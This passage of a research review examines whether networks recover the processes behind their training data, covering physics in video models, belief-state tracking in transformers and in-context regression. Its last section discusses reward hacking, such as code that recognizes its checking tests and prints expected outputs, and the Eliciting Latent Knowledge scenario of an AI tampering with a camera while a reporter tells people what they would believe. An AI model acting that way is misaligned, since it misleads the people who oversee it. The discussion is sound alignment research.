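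The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, balls, bars, jars and sticks fell and knocked into one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations out of training, and ten people judged whether generated videos of those ten looked physically possible. They rejected 67% of the videos from a model trained on six combinations, 18% from one trained on 30 and 10% from one trained on 60. The models trained on more combinations also had more data, but the first model did well on its own six combinations (3% rejected), which suggests that variety mattered more. However, the judges went by first impressions, and a video can look possible without matching what the simulator would have produced.

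### Copying the nearest case

In one experiment, the training videos contained only speeds of 1–1.25 and 3.75–4. Given a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards one of these ranges. It mostly kept the right speed when the gap between the ranges was narrower, or when a training set of the same size included a few intermediate speeds.

For collisions, Kang and colleagues left out square blocks of speed combinations, much as Hu and colleagues had left out a block of sums. Errors stayed small inside blocks surrounded by training data and became large beyond the outer edge of the data. But surrounding data can't be enough, and the width of the gap must also matter, because the missing speeds between 1.25 and 3.75 had training data on both sides too.

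Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. As further evidence, they trained a model on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and when they gave it slower balls, it sped them up. When the training set also included mirror images, in which balls moved left, some of the slow balls reversed direction after the opening frames. Copying the example closest in velocity would not explain the reversal, since a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any ball moving left. If the model copied the closest example, closeness must have depended on something other than the difference in velocity.

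The researchers compared four attributes two at a time to find out which ones a model was most likely to keep. For colour and shape, the training videos showed red balls and blue squares, and the test videos began with a red square or a blue ball. Right after the opening frames, the model turned the red square into a ball and the blue ball into a square in all 1,400 test cases, matching its training videos by changing the shape rather than the colour. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, a model changed the ball's size and kept its colour in all 202 test cases. Models also changed shape rather than size or speed, and speed rather than colour or size. The resulting order, from most to least likely to be kept, is colour, size, speed, shape.

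These tests used extreme values, such as speeds of 1 and 4. When the values covered continuous ranges, the preferences were weaker, and the models mostly preserved unfamiliar combinations of size and speed. But the models still made slow blue balls much faster if the blue balls in training had been fast. In a control where every ball was red, sizes and speeds stayed correct.

The order may reflect how much of the picture each change affects. Recolouring a square changes all its pixels, while turning it into a ball changes mainly the corners. Turning a ring into a ball changes many more pixels, so the researchers repeated the colour and shape test with rings. The model sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring, so it no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape. This supports the explanation, but Kang and colleagues did not measure how closely the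 preferences follow the size of the change.

The colour tests are better evidence of the models' inductive bias than of a failure to learn physics. If every red object in training is a ball, "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are balls" fit the training videos equally well. The constant-speed tests are stronger evidence of a failure to learn physics, because a single simple rule covered all the training videos and would also have covered the new speeds.

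### Lamps in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a swinging lamp. They adapted six video models, already trained on large video collections, using 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training loss measured how well a model removed noise from the clips and contained no term for physical laws. Each model received the first frame and the motion of the ceiling, then generated 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces, with each later piece continuing from the one before.

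Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing. Afterwards, they responded to the shaking itself. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a clip, the best model, Wan, changed the lamp's motion accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

Without shaking or friction, the angle θ between the lamp's rod and the vertical obeys

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ,

where θ″ is the angular acceleration, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the lamp's effective length. Li and colleagues tested three effects, or tiers, each of which depends on finer details of the motion than the one before.

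The first is resonance. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and a lamp with an effective length of 1 metre swings back and forth about once every 2 seconds. If the ceiling moves much more slowly than this, the lamp moves with it. If the ceiling moves at about this rate, the swing builds up. Much faster shaking hardly moves the lamp. All six models reproduced this pattern, and at resonance the size of the response was within 6% of the true value.

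The second effect is that the lamp rises at both ends of its swing, because the rigid rod keeps it on a circle. If the lamp is a distance D from the pivot, moving it sideways by x raises it by about x²/(2D). With D = 1 metre, a 30-centimetre displacement raises it by about 4.5 centimetres. None of the inputs described this rise. Five models kept the lamp close to its circle, but in the sixth, SANA, it strayed from the circle on larger swings.

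The third effect is the hardest to see. Since sin θ is smaller than θ, gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly on wide swings than the small-angle rule predicts, and each swing takes longer. The period is approximately

T₀(1 + θ₀²/16),

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ the largest angle, in radians. Between 10° and 60° the exact period grows by 7.1%, from 2.01 to 2.15 seconds for an effective length of 1 metre. In training, the correction behind this effect made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement of the swing, compared with 5.8% for the rise along the arc.

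To test the third effect, the researchers gave each model two seconds of a true swing ending at the chosen angle and let it continue with the ceiling still. Five models lengthened the period at both 45° and 60°, typically by 0.60 to 1.32 times the correct amount. To check whether the models had copied the timing from those two seconds, the researchers substituted a false swing whose period did not depend on its size. The lengthening fell by only 0.02 to 0.20 times the correct amount, so the models must have derived most of the effect from the lamp's state at the end of the two seconds.

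These tests do not go very far beyond the training data. Training included a few wide swings, with 1.0% of the two-second stretches passing 45°, but no releases from rest at a wide angle. The test lengths ran from 0.70 to 1.76 metres, while training covered 0.81 to 1.51. At the shortest test length, Wan and two other models always swung the lamp at a rate that implied a length below the training range, and at the longest, they always implied a length above it. A model that copied the nearest training case would have swung the lamp at the rate of the shortest or longest lamp from training.

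Still, a model could succeed at these lengths without the exact law. The period is proportional to the square root of the length, and the graph of a square root is nearly straight over this range. A straight line through the periods of the shortest and longest training lamps would be off by only about 1.5% at 0.70 and 1.76 metres. By comparison, Kang's fastest test balls were 50% faster than any in training.

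### Law, starting state and propagation

When Li and colleagues gave the models a single frame of the tilted lamp instead of two seconds of motion, only Wan still lengthened the period, and it did so in three of four sets of runs. The other models shrank the swing, gave it the wrong timing or did not move the lamp. Hunyuan, the second most accurate model on ordinary clips, left the lamp motionless in the air in every run that started at 60°. When the lamp started at 10° or 20°, all six models nearly always made it swing.

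What happens next depends on the lamp's position and velocity as well as on the law. A single frame shows only the position, so a model has to assume that the lamp is at rest and about to fall. In training, the lamp always started at rest and moved only once the ceiling did. The rule that a lamp in a single frame stays where it is until something shakes it would have fitted those clips as well as the law did, which may be why most models failed.

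A model with the right law and starting state must still hand the state over from one two-second piece to the next, and it can do so only through the frames. When the researchers replaced a model's own frames with true ones at each handover, the error in the lamp's sideways position after the first two seconds fell by 61–76%. Repeating one still frame instead made the error about ten times as large, so the models do use the motion in earlier frames. More frequent handovers increased the damping in Wan's swings by up to a factor of two, much as the step size can affect a conventional simulation.

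Li and colleagues conclude that a model may generate a wrong video because it has the objects' state wrong, rather than because it hasn't learned the physical law. This can't explain the failures of Kang's models, which changed the ball's speed even though the three opening frames they were given showed how fast it was moving.

The lamp models also reproduced sudden events poorly. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on videos of lamps, double pendulums and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. When a real block hits the floor, its rotation slows abruptly. In the generated videos, the block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have. The compression preserved the impacts, and supplying true frames did not correct the error. The models may reproduce impacts poorly because an impact occupies only a moment of the video, whereas a wide angle affects the period of every swing.

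All these tests compare outputs. Li and colleagues count a law as learned if new videos obey it, whatever form it takes inside the model. The results therefore don't show whether Wan represents the lamp's angle and velocity, or whether it updates them according to the equation.

### Tests of general-purpose models

Video models without such specialized training fail much simpler tests. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a picture of a ball on a track and compared the generated motion with a simulation. A ball released from rest can't climb above its starting height, but when the prompt didn't say what would happen, the generated balls crossed 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than their starting point.

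On wavy tracks, a real ball is fastest in the valleys, because its speed depends on the total height it has lost. In eight of the nine models, the ball reached its top speed earlier, on the way down, and a steady overall slope barely accelerated it. Its speed seems to depend on the slope near the ball over the past fraction of a second. Bounces were also inconsistent. A bounce law derived from each model's single bounces improved predictions of the ball's path off three deflectors for only one of six models.

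Details of the request that should not change the physics had large effects. When the prompt said that the ball would come to rest in a tray, six of seven models put it there at least 98% of the time. With a neutral prompt, they did so between 2% and 67% of the time, partly because the balls moved more slowly and many clips ended too soon. In three-second clips, gravity appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong as in eight-second clips of the same scene, because the models stretched the motion to fill the time. In three models, adding a bump to the track shifted the ball's path slightly before the ball reached the bump, which can happen when a model generates all the frames together but not in a simulation that runs forward in time.

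*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten video models follow a stated gravity, friction or starting speed. It estimated the physics of each generated video by finding the simulation that best matched it. When the requested gravity was the Moon's (1.62 m/s²), one leading model made objects accelerate downward at 11.8 m/s². Across the ten models, the correlation between requested and estimated gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 when the method was applied to true simulations. A scene's outcome was a poor guide to its physics, since in 929 of 2,385 cases the right event occurred despite a large error in gravity.

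Training on simulated videos with known settings reduced these errors. On four types of interaction left out of training, one model's gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%. The objects and the ranges of gravity and friction were familiar from training, so the model again improved on new combinations, but this didn't test it on values outside those ranges.

### Information that the videos do not reflect

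In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) calculated gravity in generated videos as 2h/t², where t is the time a ball takes to fall from height h. For one version of the video generator Wan, the average was 1.81 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. At that acceleration, a ball dropped from 2 metres lands after 1.5 seconds instead of 0.64. After the researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 100 clips of single falling balls, the average rose to 6.43 m/s².

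Such absolute figures are hard to interpret because they depend on clip length, and slow playback looks the same as weak gravity. A second test avoids this problem by dropping two balls at the same time from different heights. When the lower ball lands, the upper one should have fallen the same distance, whatever the strength of gravity or the playback speed. Before fine-tuning, the upper ball in Wan's videos covered that distance 4.2 frames too quickly on average. After fine-tuning, the difference was about one frame, although no training clip had shown two balls.

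Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that the model already contained most of the relevant knowledge and gave it too little weight. But a model that can already track objects might also learn a simple rule of falling from 100 clips, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

More direct evidence comes from inside the models. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, used videos of possible events and of impossible ones, such as an object disappearing. They ran the denoising process backwards from each video to recover the model activity that would have led to it. They then trained linear probes on that activity to distinguish possible from impossible videos, keeping the model frozen as in some of the orbit experiments. For a version of Wan, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Linear probes on the compressed videos did no better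 than chance, so the transformer itself must have made the difference linearly readable.

Videos from the same families of models often break physical laws, so the models seem to contain information that their output does not reflect. But the 81% comes from videos that the researchers supplied, not from the models' own failed clips, so it doesn't show that a model encodes that an event is impossible while generating it. The probes worked best in the middle and later layers, but adding noise to early layers often did more damage to the plausibility of generated videos. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational overall.

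### Why some tests succeed and others fail

Distance from the training data accounts for much of the difference. The successes involve new combinations of familiar parts, narrow gaps in the training data, or lengths up to 17% outside the training range, while Kang's worst errors came from wider gaps and more extreme values. No experiment has yet tested the two systems equally far outside their training ranges. That would require a lamp about 2.3 metres long to match Kang's fastest balls.

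Specialized training also matters. With it, a version of Wan reproduced all three effects for lamps, but in *Motion Without State*, where it had no such training, it let balls over two of six impassable barriers. The lamp clips evidently did not activate a grasp of mechanics that applies to any scene, or at least nobody has shown that they did.

Earlier training on ordinary video has had mixed effects. Li and colleagues trained two smaller models on the lamp clips alone. These models fitted the clips more closely than Wan and, when given a two-second history, also lengthened the period. But they were much less reliable on unfamiliar lengths, and they merged three lamps into one because every training clip had shown a single lamp in the centre. In Kang's experiments, by contrast, a model with earlier training on internet videos had a speed error of 0.91 outside the training range, compared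 with 0.36 for a model trained from scratch. The models, systems and training methods all differed, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

Several proposed causes remain untested. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suspect that slow-motion footage in the training data, compression of the frames, and training that favours attractive pictures all weaken gravity, but they did not vary any of these. *Motion Without State* attributes the missing physical state to diffusion models generating a whole clip at once. That isn't enough to explain the problem, because the lamp models also generate each two-second piece as a whole and still reproduce the pendulum's behaviour. Training the same model on the same data to generate frames one at a time, in order, would test the idea directly.

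Researchers can also add physics to the training objective. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, estimated an object's velocity v in successive frames and penalized any departure from

v_next − 2v + v_previous = 0,

which holds whenever acceleration is constant. Velocities of 1, 3 and 5 satisfy it, since 5 − 6 + 1 = 0. So does an object that has vanished, so the researchers added a second term that compares its appearance with a simulated video. They report better motion even for heights, speeds and amounts of friction outside the training range. In this case people supplied the constant acceleration, as they had supplied Newton's laws of motion in the graph network for planets, and the model did not have to discover it from the videos.

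## Hidden random sources and regression tasks

The moves of an Othello game determine the board. Other processes involve chance and hide their state, so an observer who knows all the rules still has to infer the state from the output. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to choose source A or source B, then prints symbols from that source. A prints 1 with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.2. The probability that the machine chooses A and prints 1 first is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that it chooses B and prints 1 first is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the first symbol is 1, the probability that the source is A is therefore 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

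The best forecast then gives another 1 a probability of 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77, which is neither source's probability of producing a 1. The best predictor tracks how likely the machine is to be in hidden state A or B, and updates that probability with every symbol, rather than running the process itself.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities inside small transformers they trained on hidden Markov sources. At each step, a hidden Markov source prints a symbol and either moves to a new hidden state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Their main source has three states and stays in the same one 90% of the time. Each state prints its own usual symbol, here called P, Q or R, 77% of the time.

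An observer's *belief* is the list of probabilities of the three states. If η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of printing x while moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing x is

ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The calculation for A and B above is a simple case of this. For the three-state source, it gives:

| Symbols so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Chance that P comes next |
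|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| P | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 67% |
| P, P | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 76% |
| P, Q | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 35% |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. A new symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and the next symbol does the same to the copies. The points for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

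The researchers tested this specific prediction by fitting a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the three probabilities. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, and a map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, its outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce a fractal from just any activity.

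But for this source, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so the transformer might represent only those probabilities, which its training requires anyway. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a source that prints two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer of this source can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

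A simpler source shows why tracking only the odds of the next symbol isn't enough. It endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and the observer doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence starts. After 01, the next bit is random. After 10, the 0 is equally likely to be the random bit, which is followed by 0, or the start of the pattern, which is followed by 1, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely to come next. But if the next bit is 0 in both cases, 010 must be followed by 0 and 100 by 1. A predictor that kept only the current odds would treat 01 and 10 alike and get one of these continuations wrong.

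The argument holds strictly for recurrent networks, because they carry only their internal state forward. A transformer can reread the earlier symbols, so it doesn't have to store the belief in one place. With the two-random-bits source, the full set of beliefs appeared in linear form only when all the layers were taken together. Training evidently tends to produce a linear code for the beliefs, but good prediction doesn't require one, since a transformer with hand-set weights predicts this source perfectly without it.

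Even an ideal observer can't match the state of a hidden source in the strict sense, because the source is in one definite state and the observer has only probabilities for each possible state. In addition, infinitely many hidden Markov sources can produce the same stream of symbols. Shai and colleagues expect networks to track beliefs about the state of the smallest one. If the real source had redundant states, no observer could detect them from the data.

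### How networks track beliefs

Each new belief depends on the previous one, but attention processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out how one-layer transformers handle this on three-state sources. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with exponentially less weight on older symbols. Such a sum can't be exactly right. For the sequence P, P in the table, adding the full corrections would give state 1 a "probability" of 1.29, where the correct value is 0.97. The activity after attention therefore forms a different fractal from that of the correct beliefs. The small network that follows converts it to the correct one, so the transformer reaches an ideal observer's beliefs by different steps.

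Sources can also have several parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five sources in parallel and encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 symbols, which did not reveal the five parts. Tracking the sources separately takes two numbers each, or 10 in all, while a joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The trained transformers used about 10 dimensions. When the researchers added dependencies that made separate beliefs inaccurate, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later. Early in training, their inductive bias therefore favoured a simpler process than the true one, even though this reduced accuracy.

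None of this shows that the transformers use the beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, with two machines that react to each other's outputs. When the researchers edited a transformer's belief about one machine, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the edited belief. This is good causal evidence, though such edits were not effective for some other pairs of machines. The paper also proves that any joint sequence of two outputs can be described as two machines in a feedback loop. Finding two such parts in a network therefore does not show that two separate machines produced its data.

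Results are weaker when the hidden variable is only a small part of the data. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while he pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), always to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text tracked an ideal observer's belief about the direction with an R² of only 0.49. A control trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41 on the same test, so most of the score didn't depend on having learned the ring. The ideal observer is a demanding standard, however, because it had full access to the model that wrote the text.

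Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six existing language models without further training. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov source, written as letters such as F, Q and V. They designed 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so those were almost certainly absent from the models' training data. After about 5,000 to 10,000 symbols the predictions stopped improving, and linear probes could then read the correct beliefs from the models' activity with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Replacing the belief in a model's activity with another one shifted its predictions to match.

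However, these models were not ideal observers. On four representative sources, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that remembers only the last 4 to 11 symbols. Probes also did surprisingly well on activity from sequences with only short-range patterns, so part of their high scores isn't specific to the full source. Editing a belief also changes the odds it includes for the next symbol. Balcells and colleagues could not establish that the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

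### A finite list of regression tasks

The language models in that study adapted to a new source through in-context learning, meaning that their weights stayed fixed. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that training on a mixture of sources makes this necessary, because predicting well requires inferring the active source from the sequence so far. The transformers that predicted pseudorandom generators with unseen parameters also had to adapt to each sequence. But those experiments didn't test whether a network does better on new cases by matching its training source or by departing from it.

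Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In their experiments, a task is a list w of eight weights. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x of eight numbers and an answer y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. It predicts each answer from that answer's input and the earlier examples. Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these tasks, chosen at random, with new inputs and noise.

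The source of the training data is therefore a finite list of tasks. The best predictor for this source updates a belief about which task is active and averages the weights accordingly:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + ... + p_M w_M,

where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum inside the exponential runs over the examples so far, so a task loses probability quickly if it fits them badly. If a new task could instead be any draw from the normal distribution, the best predictor would be ridge regression:

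ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples while pulling the weights slightly towards zero, and it doesn't need a list.

For example, suppose each task has a single weight w, the list contains only the tasks w = −1 and w = 1, and a new task has w = 2. After one example with x = 1 and y = 2, the list predictor estimates a weight of almost exactly 1, and ridge regression estimates 2/1.25 = 1.6. After 15 such examples, ridge regression estimates 30/15.25 ≈ 1.97, while the list predictor still estimates 1.

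Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks performed almost exactly like the list predictor. They were nearly optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. Networks trained on many more tasks performed like ridge regression and solved new tasks nearly optimally.

To locate the switch, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks on more sequences from the same tasks. This eventually made the networks less like ridge regression if the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), and more like it if the number was above. The networks above the threshold had enough evidence about the list to use it. In the standard training run, a network with 32,768 tasks saw about 3,900 sequences from each, and the list predictor would have given it a lower training loss.

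Imprecise memory of the tasks doesn't seem to explain the networks' success on new tasks, because they also beat a predictor that blurred every task on the list by the amount that worked best for new tasks. A smaller network had a threshold of only 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks. Making that network deeper or wider raised the threshold, so added capacity helped it match the true source but made generalizing beyond that source harder.

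This is the clearest counterexample so far to the claim that networks generalize by recovering the process behind their data, if that means the process that produced the training sequences. The networks succeeded on new tasks only when they had departed from that process.

### Why the networks switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a network's predictions as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor, which uses the list, and a generalizing one, such as ridge regression. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

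γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C,

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training tasks. C is a penalty for its extra complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing its code and data. The values of α, γ and one constant in C come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. As evidence for the list builds up, the network may switch to memorizing. More tasks raise C and delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling C would quadruple the delay. With only three fitted numbers, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions on average. Larger networks had a smaller penalty, which fits Raventós's finding that capacity can raise the threshold.

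The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós's group quadrupled the training time of their small network, and it still approached ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approach both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but approach the memorizing one faster. Extrapolating from this trend, they think the networks would probably switch to the memorizing predictor eventually.

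*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), examines the circuits that transformers use on a related task. Each training sequence came from one of K Markov chains with ten visible states, where the next state depends only on the current one. One circuit, which generalizes, finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what followed them. Another, which memorizes, averages information from the whole sequence into a code for the chain. When the researchers copied this code from one sequence into another, the network used the probabilities of the chain the code came from.

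Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. Below one of them, at about 94 chains, the network memorized without reaching the best general method. They explain this as a race between a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes. Slowing the growth of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold. Slowing one circuit doesn't change how complex either solution is, so complexity alone can't explain which one the network learns.

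With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network first generalized and later memorized. The delay before memorization grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be about four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000. Above 7,000, the researchers expect generalization to last, because the network can't reliably store and retrieve so many chains. If they are right, a network can keep generalizing because it can't match the source of its training data.

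### Which process is the true one?

A defender of the original claim can reply that the list of tasks was itself a sample. The experimenters drew the tasks from a normal distribution, then drew sequences from the tasks. A new task is another draw from that distribution, so ridge regression is the right predictor for it, and on this view the successful networks did recover the process. Raventós's group describe their result in similar terms, as learning the optimal estimator for the model that generated the tasks. They also report that when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the networks again learned the best predictor for that distribution. The networks therefore learn something about the task distribution from the tasks they see, rather than using ridge regression whatever the data.

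But after thousands of sequences per task, someone who understood both stages would have worked out the list. They would use it for training tasks and keep ridge regression for sequences that seemed to come from a new task. Networks above the threshold behave like ridge regression on both kinds of task, so at best they match only the first stage of the process. The two-stage description also applies to the networks trained on 64 tasks, but those networks learned the list instead.

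If we choose the true process after seeing the results, calling it the list when a network memorizes and the wider family when it generalizes, no result could count against the claim. A fair test has to fix the family in advance and then try tasks outside it.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind using tasks with ten weights whose squares add up to 1, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They drew a new task for every training sequence, but only from a cap, the set of points within a chosen angle of one pole. Networks trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Once the angle reached about 120°, or 135° with noisy answers, the networks solved tasks across the whole sphere.

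No stage of this process could have produced those tasks. The ideal predictor for a 120° cap gives them zero probability. For a task at the opposite pole, it can't do much better than picking a task on the edge of the cap, 60° away. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more also solved tasks whose squared weights add up to less than 1, although no such tasks occurred in training. Goddard and colleagues leave open what assumptions about the tasks would make an ideal predictor behave like these networks.

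The missing region is smaller than the angles suggest. Most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it, and a 135° cap more than 99%. The networks may need training on nearly all kinds of linear task before they treat the rest in the same way. Still, they did generalize to the rest, and nothing in their training rewarded this. Within narrow caps, matching the source helped networks do better with few examples than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the weights.

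The defender could widen the family again and say that the true process is "any linear task". That family contains both the training and test tasks, but nobody drew the data from it. The claim would then be that a network succeeds on new tasks when its predictions suit some process that could have produced those tasks, which is nearly true by definition. To make the claim more informative, the defender would have to predict which of the many wider families a network will learn. That requires knowing the network's inductive bias, capacity and training time, as well as the process that generated its data.

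## What process lies behind training data about values

In the regression experiments, the true process could be either the list of tasks or the distribution that the tasks came from. The process behind training data about values is even more open to dispute, because nobody wrote it down beforehand.

Developers use several kinds of data to train language models to behave well. Human raters judge a model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements so that it can score further answers. People write principles for the model to follow and dialogues for it to imitate. Programs automatically reward results they can check, such as code that passes its tests. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that these are all ordinary deep learning methods with different data. A model gets its general abilities from learning to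 predict the next word of internet text, and it becomes helpful through the same training on helpful dialogues.

Literally, ratings come from raters and automatic rewards come from scoring programs. Both make mistakes. If a program checks code by running three tests, code that recognizes those tests and prints the expected results earns the full reward. A network that recovered this source exactly would have learned everything the program rewards, including code that exploits its gaps. Developers instead want the network to recover what the raters, authors and programmers were trying to express.

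### Fifty wrong labels

Suppose a rater approves or rejects 1,000 answers to factual questions. The rater approves all 600 true answers. Of the 400 false ones, the rater rejects 350 and approves 50 that cite documents in a language the rater can't read. The rule "approve what this rater would approve" matches all 1,000 labels, while "approve what is true" matches only 950, so training favours the first rule.

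The advantage can be measured in bits, as in Solomonoff's method. A network that knows which answers are false, but nothing about the rater's blind spot, can at best give each false answer a 1 in 8 chance of approval. Its total prediction error is about 217 bits, while a perfect model of the rater has none. However, the network may already have a concept of truth from earlier training and would have to learn the rater's habits from scratch. If describing those habits took an extra 1,000 bits, the concept of truth would give the shorter overall account of the data up to about 4,600 answers. After that, the model of the rater would give the shorter account, so more data of the same kind would make the outcome worse.

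This happens only if the errors are predictable. If the rater had approved the 50 false answers by pressing the wrong button, nothing in the answers would show where the slips occurred. A network could fit those labels only by memorizing them, and for new answers it could do no better than predict the truth and allow for occasional slips.

### Translator and simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The network has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so it should contain information about the tampering. They propose adding a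 second output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answers.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the room. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and reports what a person who saw them would believe. If the tampering is flawless, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

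The simulator is the reporter that has recovered the data-generating process, because the labels came from people watching videos. Christiano and colleagues accept that it is in a sense the correct model of the labels. Here, recovering the literal source of the data is the failure that developers want to avoid. If people make predictable mistakes, training favours the simulator, as in the rater example. If they make none, the two reporters fit the labels equally well. This is a case of underspecification, and the network's inductive bias determines which reporter it learns.

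Better labels solve only part of the problem. Suppose a person secretly exploits one of 100 known weaknesses in the camera system and then labels the result. A reporter that simulates an ordinary watcher might get the case wrong, because that watcher might not think of the weakness. A reporter that simulates a thorough watcher, who checks all 100, would get it right, but it would still fail if an AI system later exploited a weakness that no person knew about.

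Christiano and colleagues also look for penalties that would make training favor the translator. A penalty on complexity should count against the simulator, which needs a whole model of a person. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, translating its state into statements about diamonds may be even more complex. A penalty on computing time is more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it fails if human judgements take little computation to simulate. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn the reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video.

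These are all worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject any training method if they can imagine one consistent story in which it fails, but they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. They expect that developers can reduce labelling errors, for example by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is better. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be tolerable, but the rate in the rater example was 1 in 20.

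*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) offers some support for the hopeful view. A reward model trained on easier mathematics problems could usefully score solutions to harder ones. But mathematics problems have definite answers, and people who label easy ones make few predictable errors, so a model of the labeller would have predicted the labels little better than a model of correctness.

A reader commenting on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects that gaps in a reward need not produce a system that exploits them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own outputs, strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, so a gap has no effect until the model happens to produce an output that exploits it. This is a fair point about models that never write uncheckable false answers, but it applies less to the rater example, where 50 such answers had already earned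 approval.

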